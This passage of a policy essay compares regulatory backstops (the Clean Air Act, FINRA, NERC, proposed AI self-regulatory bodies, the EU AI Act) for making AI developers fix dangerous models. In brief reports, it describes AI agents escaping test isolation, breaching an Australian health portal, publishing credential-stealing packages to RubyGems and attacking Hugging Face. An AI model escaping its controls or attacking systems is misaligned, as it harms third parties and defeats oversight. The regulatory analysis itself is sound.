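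A reporting deadline would have shortened part of the delay. OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to discover the breach and another 29 days to report it. If it had been required to report within 72 hours of discovery, the government would have heard by about 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The deadline would not have sped up the discovery itself, and it could give developers a reason not to look hard for breaches. The review seems to address this problem, since Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that companies making timely reports should get some protection from penalties. A duty to monitor agents while they run would address it more directly.

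The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" crime for a developer that does not take reasonable steps to stop its model from causing harm. Prosecutors might then not have to prove that anyone at the company intended a break-in. Police have not investigated OpenAI, on the ground that nobody formally reported a crime.

So far the government has announced penalties and duties to test and report, but no power to make a developer repair a model or to restrict the model during repairs. If the final law also lacks these powers, Australia will be able to punish a developer that leaves a dangerous agent running, but may still have to ask the developer to turn it off. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, has asked where the government will find people qualified to test models and investigate incidents, and a power to order repairs would increase the need for them.

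The government also wants AI companies to train models in Australia, partly because it expects this to give officials more access to the companies and influence over them. TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have partnerships in large planned data centres that still need government clearance. Servers in Australia would be easier to inspect or disconnect. However, Part 3A would not automatically treat them as critical, because a data centre generally qualifies only if it works mainly for governments or the owners of other critical assets. A developer that kept a copy of the model in another country could also keep running the agent from there.

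## A government agency behind another regulator: clean air plans, FINRA and an AI equivalent

Australia's Part 3A deals with companies that fail to act, but regulators can fail too. A state may write a weak pollution plan, or an industry body may stop enforcing its own rules, and companies can then do harm while obeying every rule that applies to them. American law has had backstops for failing regulators in stockbroking since 1938 and in air pollution since 1970. Most of the 2026 proposals for a new AI regulator borrow from the stockbroking version.

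### State plans for clean air

Under the Clean Air Act, EPA sets national limits on common pollutants such as ozone, and each state writes a plan for meeting them, choosing how much to require of its power plants, factories and drivers. If a plan is missing or inadequate, EPA itself has to write one and enforce it against the polluters, because under the Constitution the federal government cannot order a state to pass laws.

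| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| State submits its plan | 3 years after EPA sets the limit |
| EPA checks that the plan is complete | up to 6 months |
| EPA approves or rejects the plan | 12 months |
| First sanction on the state | 18 months after rejection |
| Second sanction | 24 months after rejection |
| Federal plan | within 2 years of rejection |

If the state and EPA take all the time they are allowed, the federal plan comes six and a half years after the new limit. The two years after a rejection are also the state's cure period, because the state can avoid a federal plan by submitting a better plan that EPA approves first.

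The sanctions mainly apply to plans for areas that already exceed a pollution limit. The first makes new factories harder to build. A company that wants to add a large source of pollution must normally arrange somewhat larger cuts elsewhere, perhaps 115 tons for a factory that will emit 100. The sanction raises the required cuts to 200 tons. The second sanction blocks most federal highway money for the area. Both sanctions hurt people whom state politicians tend to listen to.

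*EPA v. EME Homer City Generation* (2014) was partly about how much warning a failing regulator should get. The Clean Air Act requires each state's plan to stop its polluters from contributing significantly to air quality violations in other states. In 2011 EPA told 27 states how much they had to cut and imposed federal plans on them in the same rule. The states objected that they could not have met a target EPA had not yet announced, and a federal appeals court agreed that they should have had a chance to meet it before EPA imposed its own plans.

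The Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to two. Justice Ginsburg's opinion relied on the text of the Act, which requires EPA to issue its plan "at any time" within the two years, so EPA could act immediately. The Act also did not require EPA to give the states their targets in advance. Justice Scalia, dissenting, thought it absurd to fail states for missing a target they had not been shown.

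The ruling lets the agency step in without giving the first regulator any time to fix the problem. That is easier to defend when the first regulator has already had three years and people downwind are breathing the pollution. But Scalia had a point about fairness, and Anthropic made a similar complaint about the June halt. A law for AI could avoid the problem by requiring the standard to be published before the time allowed for compliance begins.

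### When the federal agency is late

Acting too late has been a bigger problem for EPA than acting too soon. States had to submit plans for reducing haze in national parks by December 2007. In January 2009, EPA found that 37 states had not submitted all or part of their plans. That finding gave EPA until January 2011 to approve state plans or write its own. EPA missed the deadline for most of those states, and environmental groups sued.

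The process went no better for the 2015 ozone limit. State plans for pollution that crosses state borders were due in October 2018, but EPA did not reject 21 of them until early 2023. It then issued a federal plan covering 23 states. Courts put the rejections on hold in about a dozen states. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to pause the federal plan as well, because EPA had not properly explained whether the plan still made sense with so many states missing. In March 2025 EPA announced it would end the plan.

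EPA might have been even slower without the Act's citizen-suit provision, which lets almost anyone sue the agency for missing a mandatory deadline. In both cases, lawsuits led to settlements that set new deadlines a judge could enforce.

Some federal plans are also too unpopular to carry out. In 1973 EPA proposed to ration petrol in Los Angeles and cut summer sales by roughly four fifths, because nothing milder would have met the ozone limit in time. The rationing never took effect. In the 1990s a court made EPA write another plan for California, and Congress cancelled it within weeks of publication. A state that expects Congress to cancel a federal plan has little reason to fear one, even when the statute requires it.

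### Brokers and power grids

Stockbrokers have a private first-line regulator. In 1938 Congress allowed them to form a self-regulatory organization (SRO), an industry body that writes and enforces binding rules under a government agency's supervision. Brokers fund its successor, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees more than 3,000 firms. A firm that FINRA expels generally cannot do business with the public.

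The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA. Most new FINRA rules need SEC approval before they take effect. The SEC normally decides within 45 days but can take up to 240. It can also enforce FINRA's rules itself, hear appeals from brokers and sanction FINRA for failing to do its job. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) emphasizes the SEC's power to "abrogate, add to, and delete from" the rules of a self-regulatory organization such as FINRA.

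The SEC rarely uses that power, and one prominent attempt failed. In 1988 it added a rule that barred stock exchanges from listing companies that reduced their existing shareholders' voting rights. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 1990 because it went beyond the purposes of the securities laws. The exchanges later adopted similar rules at the SEC's urging.

A worse failure came to light in 1994. At the time, dealers on the Nasdaq market could quote prices in eighths of a dollar. Two finance professors, William Christie and Paul Schultz, found that for 70 of 100 heavily traded stocks, dealers hardly ever used the odd eighths. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. Somebody who bought 1,000 shares and sold them straight back lost at least $250 to the dealers, compared with $125 if the gap had been one eighth.

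The dealers' SRO, FINRA's predecessor, had known of concerns about this pricing but done little about them. In 1996 the SEC censured it, and it agreed to spend another $100 million on enforcement over five years and to give people from outside the industry at least half its board seats. The backstop worked, but only after two outsiders had found the pattern in public data. Outsiders would find it harder to do the same for AI, because most of the evidence about a developer's safety work is inside the company.

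Electricity has a slightly different arrangement. After a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in 2003, Congress made reliability standards mandatory. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a private body, writes them. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) can approve a standard, send it back, or order NERC to propose one on a specific matter, but it cannot write one itself.

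NERC can produce a standard quickly when FERC orders one, but progress can be very slow without an order. In April 2013 gunmen damaged 17 transformers at a substation near San Jose, California. In March 2014 FERC gave NERC 90 days to propose a physical security standard, and NERC delivered it in under 80. After a freeze caused blackouts in Texas and nearby states in 2011, NERC relied on voluntary guidance about preparing power plants for winter. A much worse freeze in 2021 cut off power to millions of Texans and killed more than 200 people. Mandatory cold-weather standards took effect in 2023.

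The statute lets FERC act against NERC for disobeying an order, so Thomas slightly overstates the point in saying that FERC cannot impose consequences if NERC's answer is inadequate. But FERC still cannot write the standard itself, so a determined NERC could keep sending back weak drafts.

### What a private regulator may do

American courts require some supervision of this kind. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not give government power to a private body unless a government agency stays in charge. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors. Four years later it upheld a revised law under which coal producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve or change them.

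A court case about horse racing tested how much control the agency needs. In 2020 Congress created a private authority to write national rules on doping and track safety, supervised by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC could reject a rule that conflicted with the statute but could not change one it merely thought unwise. In November 2022 the federal appeals court in New Orleans held that this gave the FTC too little control. Within six weeks Congress gave the FTC power to add to and modify the authority's rules, much as the SEC can modify FINRA's.

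That settled the complaint about rulemaking, but in 2024 the same court objected to enforcement, because the authority could investigate, charge and penalize people, and the FTC could review a case only afterwards. The appeals court in St. Louis thought later review was enough. In June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside both decisions and told the courts to reconsider in light of *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. In that case, decided three days earlier, it had upheld a telephone subsidy for which a private company does the calculations, because the Federal Communications Commission makes the final decisions.

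FINRA has faced a similar challenge. A FINRA panel found that the broker Alpine Securities had misused customers' money and ordered it to stop. FINRA then accused Alpine of continuing and started a fast-track case to expel it. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA could not expel the firm until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. Expulsion would probably have put Alpine out of business before any government official looked at the case. The ruling was preliminary and narrow, and FINRA could continue with its hearing. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025.

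In July 2026, Thomas still treated both questions as unresolved. An AI version of FINRA would be easier to defend if its supervisor could rewrite the rules and enforce them directly, and if no sanction severe enough to ruin a company could take effect until the supervisor had reviewed it.

### Licensed private regulators for AI

Some proposals for AI use several private regulators that compete for business. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark want governments to set the outcome and private regulators to work out how to achieve it. For instance, to reduce the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon, the government would require every frontier developer to hire a licensed testing company. Government-appointed experts would judge whether each testing company's methods justified high confidence that the model was safe. Developers could choose a cheaper or faster tester,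 but in theory they could not choose one with lower standards.

The backstop is the government's power to restrict, suspend or revoke a tester's licence. Hadfield and Clark admit that this fails if governments do not oversee the testers. They cite as examples the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the weak federal oversight of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. They also expect the government's job to become easier, because it might supervise five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies.

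Frontier AI does not offer that saving. With perhaps six developers to regulate, the market might support three testing companies with two clients each. If the government revoked one company's licence, two developers would have no regulator, and the other testing companies would have to take them on at short notice. A second revocation would leave one company with no competitors. Auditing faced a similar problem after the collapse of Arthur Andersen in 2002 left four large accounting firms. Many observers thought that fear of reducing the number to three helped KPMG avoid prosecution in 2005. A law for AI would need to provide a temporary regulator, probably the government itself, or officials would hesitate to revoke a licence.

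*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme. A government commission would license private bodies to certify developers and audit them every year. Certification would protect developers from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If a private body ignored violations, the commission could revoke its licence, and all its clients would lose their protection at once.

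That penalty is meant to stop developers from choosing the most lenient private certifier. Suppose Company A saves $20 million a year with a lax certifier and would face $200 million in lawsuits without protection. The saving is worthwhile only if the yearly chance of revocation is below 10%. That chance also depends on the certifier's other clients, so A has a reason to care how they behave and may lose its protection through no fault of its own. Ball calls the penalty a blunt instrument and expects the commission to save it for serious misconduct, which makes lesser failures harder to deal with. After a revocation, injured people could sue again, so the courts would take over from the certifier. They could award damages, but nobody would be monitoring the developer in the meantime.

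Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, describe a closely related design in which the government licenses private assessors, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), to judge whether a developer's safety measures are adequate. The FRONTIER Act also has licensed assessors. An Ohio bill would give developers that submit to an IVO weaker legal protection, in which a court would presume they had taken reasonable care but an injured person could try to prove otherwise. Hadfield and Freedman argue that only a government can legitimately grant and withdraw these licences, because decisions about acceptable risk involve values as well as engineering. They also warn that voluntary self-regulation can weaken support for a binding law by making a problem look solved.

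### Proposals for an AI version of FINRA

In 2026 attention moved to a single industry body. Thomas proposed an AI equivalent of FINRA in April, and Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) adopted the idea in June, calling its version a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO. Industry would fund it, independent directors and industry representatives would sit on its board, and a federal agency such as the Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department would supervise it and hold a final veto. Developers of frontier models would have to join.

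At first, FARO would mostly check that developers followed their own published safety frameworks. Private auditors would review each company once a year. Before releasing a substantially new model, a developer would formally confirm that it had followed its framework. Standards for the models themselves would come later.

The audits would include something like a cure period. Before a report became final, the company could respond to the auditor's findings and provide a plan for fixing the problems. The report would then go confidentially to FARO. This gives developers a reason to be open with auditors. But Google sets no deadline for the fixes, and a veto is little help when nobody has acted. If FARO accepted a plan and the developer failed to carry it out, the supervising agency would need its own access to the audit reports and the power to order the fixes.

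Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a similar plan in July, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He suggests that developers voluntarily submit models to a new standards body up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before going on sale in the United States. The body might update its tests every quarter and could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if the danger justified one. Hassabis says only that laboratories would work with the body to address critical flaws found after release, and he states no consequence for a developer that refuses or takes too long.

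According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block releases from the agency's first day. This would be a form of licensing. It would avoid relying on a private regulator that might fail, but the public agency could fail too.

The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, helped develop the administration's own version. Claims Journal carried Bloomberg's report in July that the plan would create an independent AI regulator reporting to the SEC. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it, and President Trump had not yet seen it. Sources could not say how the new body would be funded, what it would test or what the SEC would do. The SEC has the most experience of supervising such bodies, but FERC also has explicit power to supervise one, NERC. Fortune's *Google DeepMind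 CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) therefore incorrectly calls the SEC the only federal agency with that power.

No decision on the Bessent plan appears to have become public since then, and the administration has moved towards voluntary commitments. On 29 September six companies signed a one-page White House accord. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them. According to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*, Bessent has since told a House committee that large laboratories must not be allowed to capture their regulators, because that would stop innovation.

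The accord has its own chain of fallbacks, all of which the company arranges. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that each company agrees to monitor its models and have an internal team fix problems. An external auditor checks the team's work. The last resort is an independent committee of the company's board, which reviews the audits and enforces repairs. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism and that Trump called it "morally binding".

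According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), officials and the companies agreed on 3 December that the companies would hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies will also aim to hold a first board-committee review by the January date. A conscientious board could make these arrangements useful. But if a board decides to delay an expensive repair, nobody above it can overrule the decision, and under the accord outsiders may never learn of it.

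### A request, a deadline and a replacement rule

Thomas's design is the only one of these with a fully developed backstop for the regulator. Every company with a model trained on at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to join the SRO. Thomas would build the supervising agency around CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing group. The agency would control the membership threshold so that existing members could not set it to suit themselves.

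An SRO can usually write rules faster than an agency, but its members may prefer to write only the minimum. Thomas therefore proposes combining FERC's power with the SEC's. The supervisor could ask for a rule on a particular subject by a statutory deadline. If the SRO's rule was late or inadequate, the supervisor could impose its own.

Suppose the SRO has no rule on how quickly a developer must repair a serious flaw, and the supervisor gives it 60 days to propose one. The members all want more time for repairs, so they propose "as soon as reasonably practicable". The supervisor finds this inadequate and publishes a draft rule requiring a repair or a temporary restriction within 10 days. It takes comments for a month and issues the final rule a month later. The companies must now meet a 10-day limit, though the supervisor might have accepted 15 days if they had proposed it, so they have a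 reason to make a serious offer next time.

This process takes about four months, so it can fill a gap in the rulebook but is too slow to fix the flaw that revealed the gap. When a developer breaks an existing rule, Thomas relies on enforcement. The SRO's staff would examine companies and try to settle disputes by agreeing on a remedy. A developer that lost a formal case could appeal to the SRO's board, then to the supervisor and finally to a federal court. These stages could easily take longer than a dangerous flaw should go unfixed.

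The supervisor could also act directly against a member without waiting for the SRO to fail. Thomas expects the SRO to handle inspections and lighter penalties, such as extra tests, and the supervisor to handle large fines and the suspension of models already on the market. This division is sensible after *Alpine*, because having a government agency order urgent suspensions avoids the question of whether a private body can impose them before the government has reviewed the case.

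Thomas thinks the possibility of direct enforcement would also push the SRO to act first, to keep control of its cases. But that possibility might have the opposite effect if each enforcer waits for the other. The design partly addresses this by giving the SRO a legal duty to enforce and letting the supervisor punish it for neglecting that duty. A fixed date on which an unresolved case passes to the supervisor would also help.

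Congress would have to pass a law to make membership compulsory and the rules binding. In the meantime, Thomas suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary version and that federal agencies buy AI only from companies that follow its standards.

### Capture by industry

The most common objection to an AI version of FINRA is that developers would control it. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) draws on financial regulation to argue that self-regulatory bodies can have a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. Regulatory capture can also start before there are any rules. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* objects that Google is helping to decide what counts as an AI problem. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has warned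 that companies may use safety rules to keep out competitors.

The main protection in Thomas's proposal is the makeup of the board. Independent members would outnumber industry members by two or three, as they do at FINRA, which has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. Companies would elect the industry members together instead of each appointing one. A new independent member would need majority support from both the independent and the industry members, so neither group could fill the board with its allies. The requirement might also favour candidates who are unwilling to upset anyone, and they would make poor regulators.

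The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* doubts that a public majority on the board is enough, because public members' interests can shift over time until the board no longer puts the public first. It proposes separating the job of defining "safe" from that of providing shared testing equipment. Neutral sources, with no money from AI companies, would fund the first, and industry would fund the second. Thomas would instead charge companies that supply computing power and let them pass on the cost, within limits set by law. This would make the SRO less dependent on any one developer, though Google and several other developers are also large suppliers of computing power.

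Thomas also argues that competition between developers would encourage enforcement, because each wants its rivals to face scrutiny. This is plausible when a rule costs some companies more than others. A developer with excellent security, for example, would welcome strict security rules. But the argument fails when companies share an interest, as in the Nasdaq scandal, where wide price gaps made money for all the dealers and so none had much reason to complain. AI developers would have a similar shared interest in long repair deadlines and narrow duties to report incidents. The supervisor should watch those rules most closely, and Congress may do better to write the deadlines into the statute.

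### A politicized supervisor

The opposite fear is that the government would have too much control. Thomas notes that since *Trump v. Slaughter* the president can dismiss the leaders of independent agencies at will, so any supervisor will follow the politics of the White House. He proposes making the private SRO independent instead. Its board members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. The supervisor could veto new members but not appoint its own.

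The private nondelegation doctrine makes this harder because it pushes towards more government control. If a court requires the supervisor to have the power to rewrite the SRO's rules, a hostile administration can use that power too. Thomas would limit the changes to subjects listed in the statute and require public comment, written reasons and court review.

Too much government involvement would create a different legal risk. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court treated the members of a board that oversees auditors as government officers and struck down part of their protection from dismissal. Congress had created that board, and the SEC appointed its members. Thomas's SRO would choose most of its own board, which should reduce this risk. But he suggests that Congress might name the first independent members, and a challenger could use that to argue that they are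 government officers too.

Thomas accepts that Congress could create a direct regulator with industry funding and high salaries, which might seem simpler than using an SRO. But he points out that Congress has never done so, whereas it has repeatedly given SROs these advantages. Pay matters because a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, by his estimate. An SRO could pay that, but it would be very surprising if Congress let a government agency do so.

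His safeguards deal much better with a supervisor that does too much than with one that does too little. The plan assumes that developers fear the supervisor's version of a rule more than their own. An administration that prefers "self-policing" may never request a rule, or may accept whatever the SRO sends, and the members will know this when they decide how strong a rule to propose. The independent board members could still insist on something stronger, but they would no longer have the threat of a supervisor's rule to help them. The Clean Air Act's citizen suits suggest a partial remedy. Congress could require the supervisor to request certain rules by fixed dates and let outsiders sue if it misses a deadline. A court could then make a reluctant supervisor act, but could not ensure that the resulting rule was good.

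## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Office can already order a frontier developer to fix a model or take it off the market, whereas Thomas's proposed supervisor would require an act of Congress. The office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive arm. Its powers come from the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024 and has brought into effect in stages.

The Act distinguishes between models, which are roughly the trained weights, and systems, which are products built around models, such as chatbots or programs that rank job applicants. The Commission and the member states share enforcement, and *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) calls this arrangement hybrid. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* explains that the AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models, while national authorities enforce the rules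 on most systems. The Act also has fallbacks for when those meant to write certain rules fail to do so.

| Acts first | Acts if that fails | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a general-purpose model | AI Office | set case by case |
| Maker of another AI system | National authority | at most 15 working days |
| Experts and companies drafting a code of practice | Commission, with common rules | until 2 August 2025 |
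| Standards bodies | Commission, with common specifications | set in the Commission's request |

### What has applied since August 2026

Developers of general-purpose models have had legal duties since 2 August 2025, although models already on sale by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026, when rules requiring chatbots to identify themselves and deepfakes to be labelled also took effect, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

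Six days earlier, a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus had come into force. Its best-known effect was to delay the rules for high-risk AI. The rules for systems such as those used in hiring or credit checks were due in August 2026 and now start on 2 December 2027. Those for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts start on 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on a further extension, because lawmakers chose fixed dates.

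The Omnibus also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The Omnibus did not change the Commission's powers over models, but it gave the AI Office new powers over some systems.

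### Making a developer fix a model

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. The Act presumes a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold Thomas proposes. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce its systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

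The Act does not make clear how far a developer must reduce a risk. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* criticizes it for in effect letting the company decide what level of risk is acceptable. Whether the trigger has been met is therefore a judgment that the developer can dispute.

Suppose the water-utility flaw described earlier turns up in a model on sale in Europe, and the developer keeps postponing the repair. The AI Office first has to learn about the flaw. Its public complaints tool does not cover the duties of model developers, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Companies that build products on the model can complain through a separate channel, and people with a professional connection to the developer can report anonymously. A scientific panel of independent experts can also send the Office a "qualified alert" if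 it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at European level.

The Office can then require documents and information from the developer under Article 91. If these are insufficient, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it test the model or appoint experts to do so. It must first consult a board of member-state representatives. It can demand access to the model, including its source code.

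Before requiring a repair, the Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that commitment legally binding and close the matter. Anthropic's promises to the Commerce Department in June served a similar purpose, but no statute defined their legal effect.

If the developer makes no acceptable offer, the Commission can use Article 93 to request that it meet its basic duties on matters such as documentation and copyright, take measures to reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a developer that ignores a request.

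Oddly, the Act sets a stricter condition for requiring a developer to reduce a systemic risk than for recalling a model. The Commission can require risk reduction only if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", while a recall only has to be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the text lets the Commission recall a model without evaluating it first. EU law requires measures to be proportionate, so I doubt that the Commission could go straight to a recall unless the danger was urgent.

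Under Article 93, the Commission can act without first giving the developer a deadline to fix the problem. The developer normally gets at least 10 working days to comment on a planned measure. In an urgent case, the Commission can act first and hear the developer afterwards, which is the closest thing the Act has to an emergency order against a model.

A developer can challenge a measure in the EU's courts immediately. General Electric could not do that with a Superfund order, and Anthropic would have had trouble doing it with the export controls. The measure stays in force during the case unless a judge suspends it. The Act does not let the Office repair a model itself, so if the developer cannot repair it, the Office can only restrict it.

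### Fines and daily penalties

The Commission can fine a model developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Grounds for a fine include breaking the rules, withholding information or access, and ignoring a measure under Article 93. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. If it expected the maximum fine, spending €40 million to fix a safety problem would make financial sense when the chance of being fined was above about 7%. If it expected a tenth of the maximum, the chance would have to be above about 67%.

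When the Commission sets a fine, it must consider how long the violation lasted, but it cannot charge a model developer by the day. The daily penalties that the Omnibus created apply to AI systems that the Office supervises. They can reach 5% of average daily turnover, or about €2.7 million a day for the same company. At that rate, they would exceed the cost of the repair after 15 days. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, also lets the Office recover the full cost of its enforcement work from a company whose system breaks the rules.

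Neither power appears to cover the duties on models. The Office could therefore fine a developer daily for a chatbot that fails to disclose that it is a machine, but not for a model that helps people attack a water supply. This seems backwards, because the second failure could do far more harm.

### National authorities and the 15-day limit

Article 79 gives the makers of other AI systems a proper cure period. Suppose that in 2028 a Polish company sells a recruitment tool that breaks the high-risk rules and unfairly rejects older applicants. Once the Polish authority establishes this, it must give the company no more than 15 working days to fix, withdraw or recall the tool. If the company fails to do so, the authority must restrict or ban the tool in Poland. The wording is stricter than in Article 93, where the Commission "may" act.

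The authority then informs the Commission and the other member states. If nobody objects within three months, the Polish measure counts as justified and the other countries must restrict the tool too. If another country objects, or the Commission thinks the measure breaks EU law, the Commission reviews it under Article 81 and must decide within six months of the original notification. If the Commission finds the measure unjustified, Poland must lift it. For practices that the Act bans outright, the deadline for objections is 30 days and the deadline for the Commission's decision is 60 days.

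Article 81 lets the Commission correct a national authority's action, but not act in the authority's place if it does nothing. If the Polish authority took no action against the tool, other countries could still ban it in their own markets. The Commission could take Poland to court for neglecting EU law, which usually takes years, but it could not take over the case the way the EPA can take over a state's clean air plan.

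Until December 2027, authorities will have little to enforce through the procedure beyond the bans and the transparency rules. Some countries were also slow to set up their authorities, which the European Union gives as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

### When the model belongs to somebody else

If the Polish tool runs on an OpenAI model and the unfairness comes from the model, the Polish company is still responsible for its tool, and the Polish authority is still the fallback if the company fails to fix it. But the company may not be able to correct the model, and the authority cannot enforce OpenAI's duties as a model developer.

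Article 75 partly addresses this by letting a national authority ask the AI Office to enforce access when it cannot finish its investigation without more information about the model. The Office must hand over, within 30 days, whatever information it considers relevant. The authority can also ask the Commission to use its own powers over the model. OpenAI is then responsible for fixing the model, and the AI Office steps in if it does not. If the information takes the full 30 days to arrive and the authority then gives the company 15 working days to respond, these steps alone take about seven weeks. The Polish company could act sooner by switching to another model.

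If OpenAI had also made the recruitment tool, the AI Office would supervise both. The Omnibus gave the Office sole responsibility for systems made by the same company or corporate group as the underlying model. The Office also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities remain responsible for some sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure, regulated products, the courts, and certain systems provided by police, border agencies and financial institutions.

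A national authority that suspects a violation in a system the Office supervises can ask the Office to act. The Office then has four months to say whether it will, and must give reasons if it won't. An early draft of the Omnibus would have required the Office to open proceedings whenever it had a reasonable suspicion. According to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act*, governments made this optional during the negotiations, and it remains optional in the final law.

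### When nobody has written the rules

The Act leaves much of the detail about model developers' duties to a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from developers, academics and campaign groups. The code was due on 2 May 2025. Under Article 56, the Commission could impose common rules of its own if the code was not finished by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office found it inadequate. The experts published it on 10 July, ten weeks late but before the August deadline, and the Commission accepted it.

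This is close to the request, deadline and replacement rule that Thomas wants for an American industry body. Developers had an incentive to accept a reasonable code, because the Commission's replacement rules would have bound all of them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. A developer that does not sign must show in some other way that it meets its duties. Signatories can expect more trust from the Commission, which will focus on whether they follow the code.

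The Omnibus removed a procedure for formally approving the code, on the ground that a code with limited legal effect does not need it. The Commission must still assess whether the code covers developers' duties and keep evaluating how well it works. I think this leaves room for the Commission to find the code inadequate later and replace it, for instance if it failed to deal with agents that escape during tests. A developer might reply that Article 56 was meant only for the original 2025 deadline.

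Article 41 has a similar fallback for technical standards, which European standards bodies are supposed to write. If they refuse, miss the deadline or produce something unsuitable, the Commission can adopt "common specifications" instead. A company that does not follow these must show that its own solution is at least as good.

The standards for high-risk systems were late, and Article 41 was written for this kind of failure, but the Commission does not appear to have adopted any common specifications. Instead, the EU postponed the high-risk rules, and the Omnibus cites the late standards as a main reason. Writing the specifications would have required much of the expertise that the standards bodies were struggling to bring together. Extending the deadline was easier, but standards bodies have little reason to hurry if they expect an extension.

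### RubyGems and the definition of a serious incident

The AI Office can use its powers only on problems it knows about, so Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Several AI agents broke out of tests or misbehaved online in 2026, and the developers did not tell the AI Office about all of these cases.

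In May 2026 OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public code library for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' login details. OpenAI apparently did not report this to the AI Office, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. OpenAI has also not said whether it reported the June break-in at the Australian Medicare portal.

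It did report a larger attack in July. During an internal cybersecurity test, about 1,200 of its agents got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and compromised part of its infrastructure.

The law does not clearly require a report of either incident. Its definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. Lawmakers wrote the definition for AI systems and did not adapt it when they added the rules on models. Stolen passwords and compromised servers may not count as harm to property, because "property" here seems to mean physical objects.

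The Commission has tried to fill the gap. Its guidelines and the code of practice both treat serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents. Under the code, a developer has five days to report such a breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The institute finds this broader reading persuasive because the point of reporting is to let the AI Office know where the risks are. But the guidelines don't bind companies or courts, and it is unclear how bad a breach has to be to count as serious. A developer could reasonably argue that a few hundred malicious packages were not serious enough.

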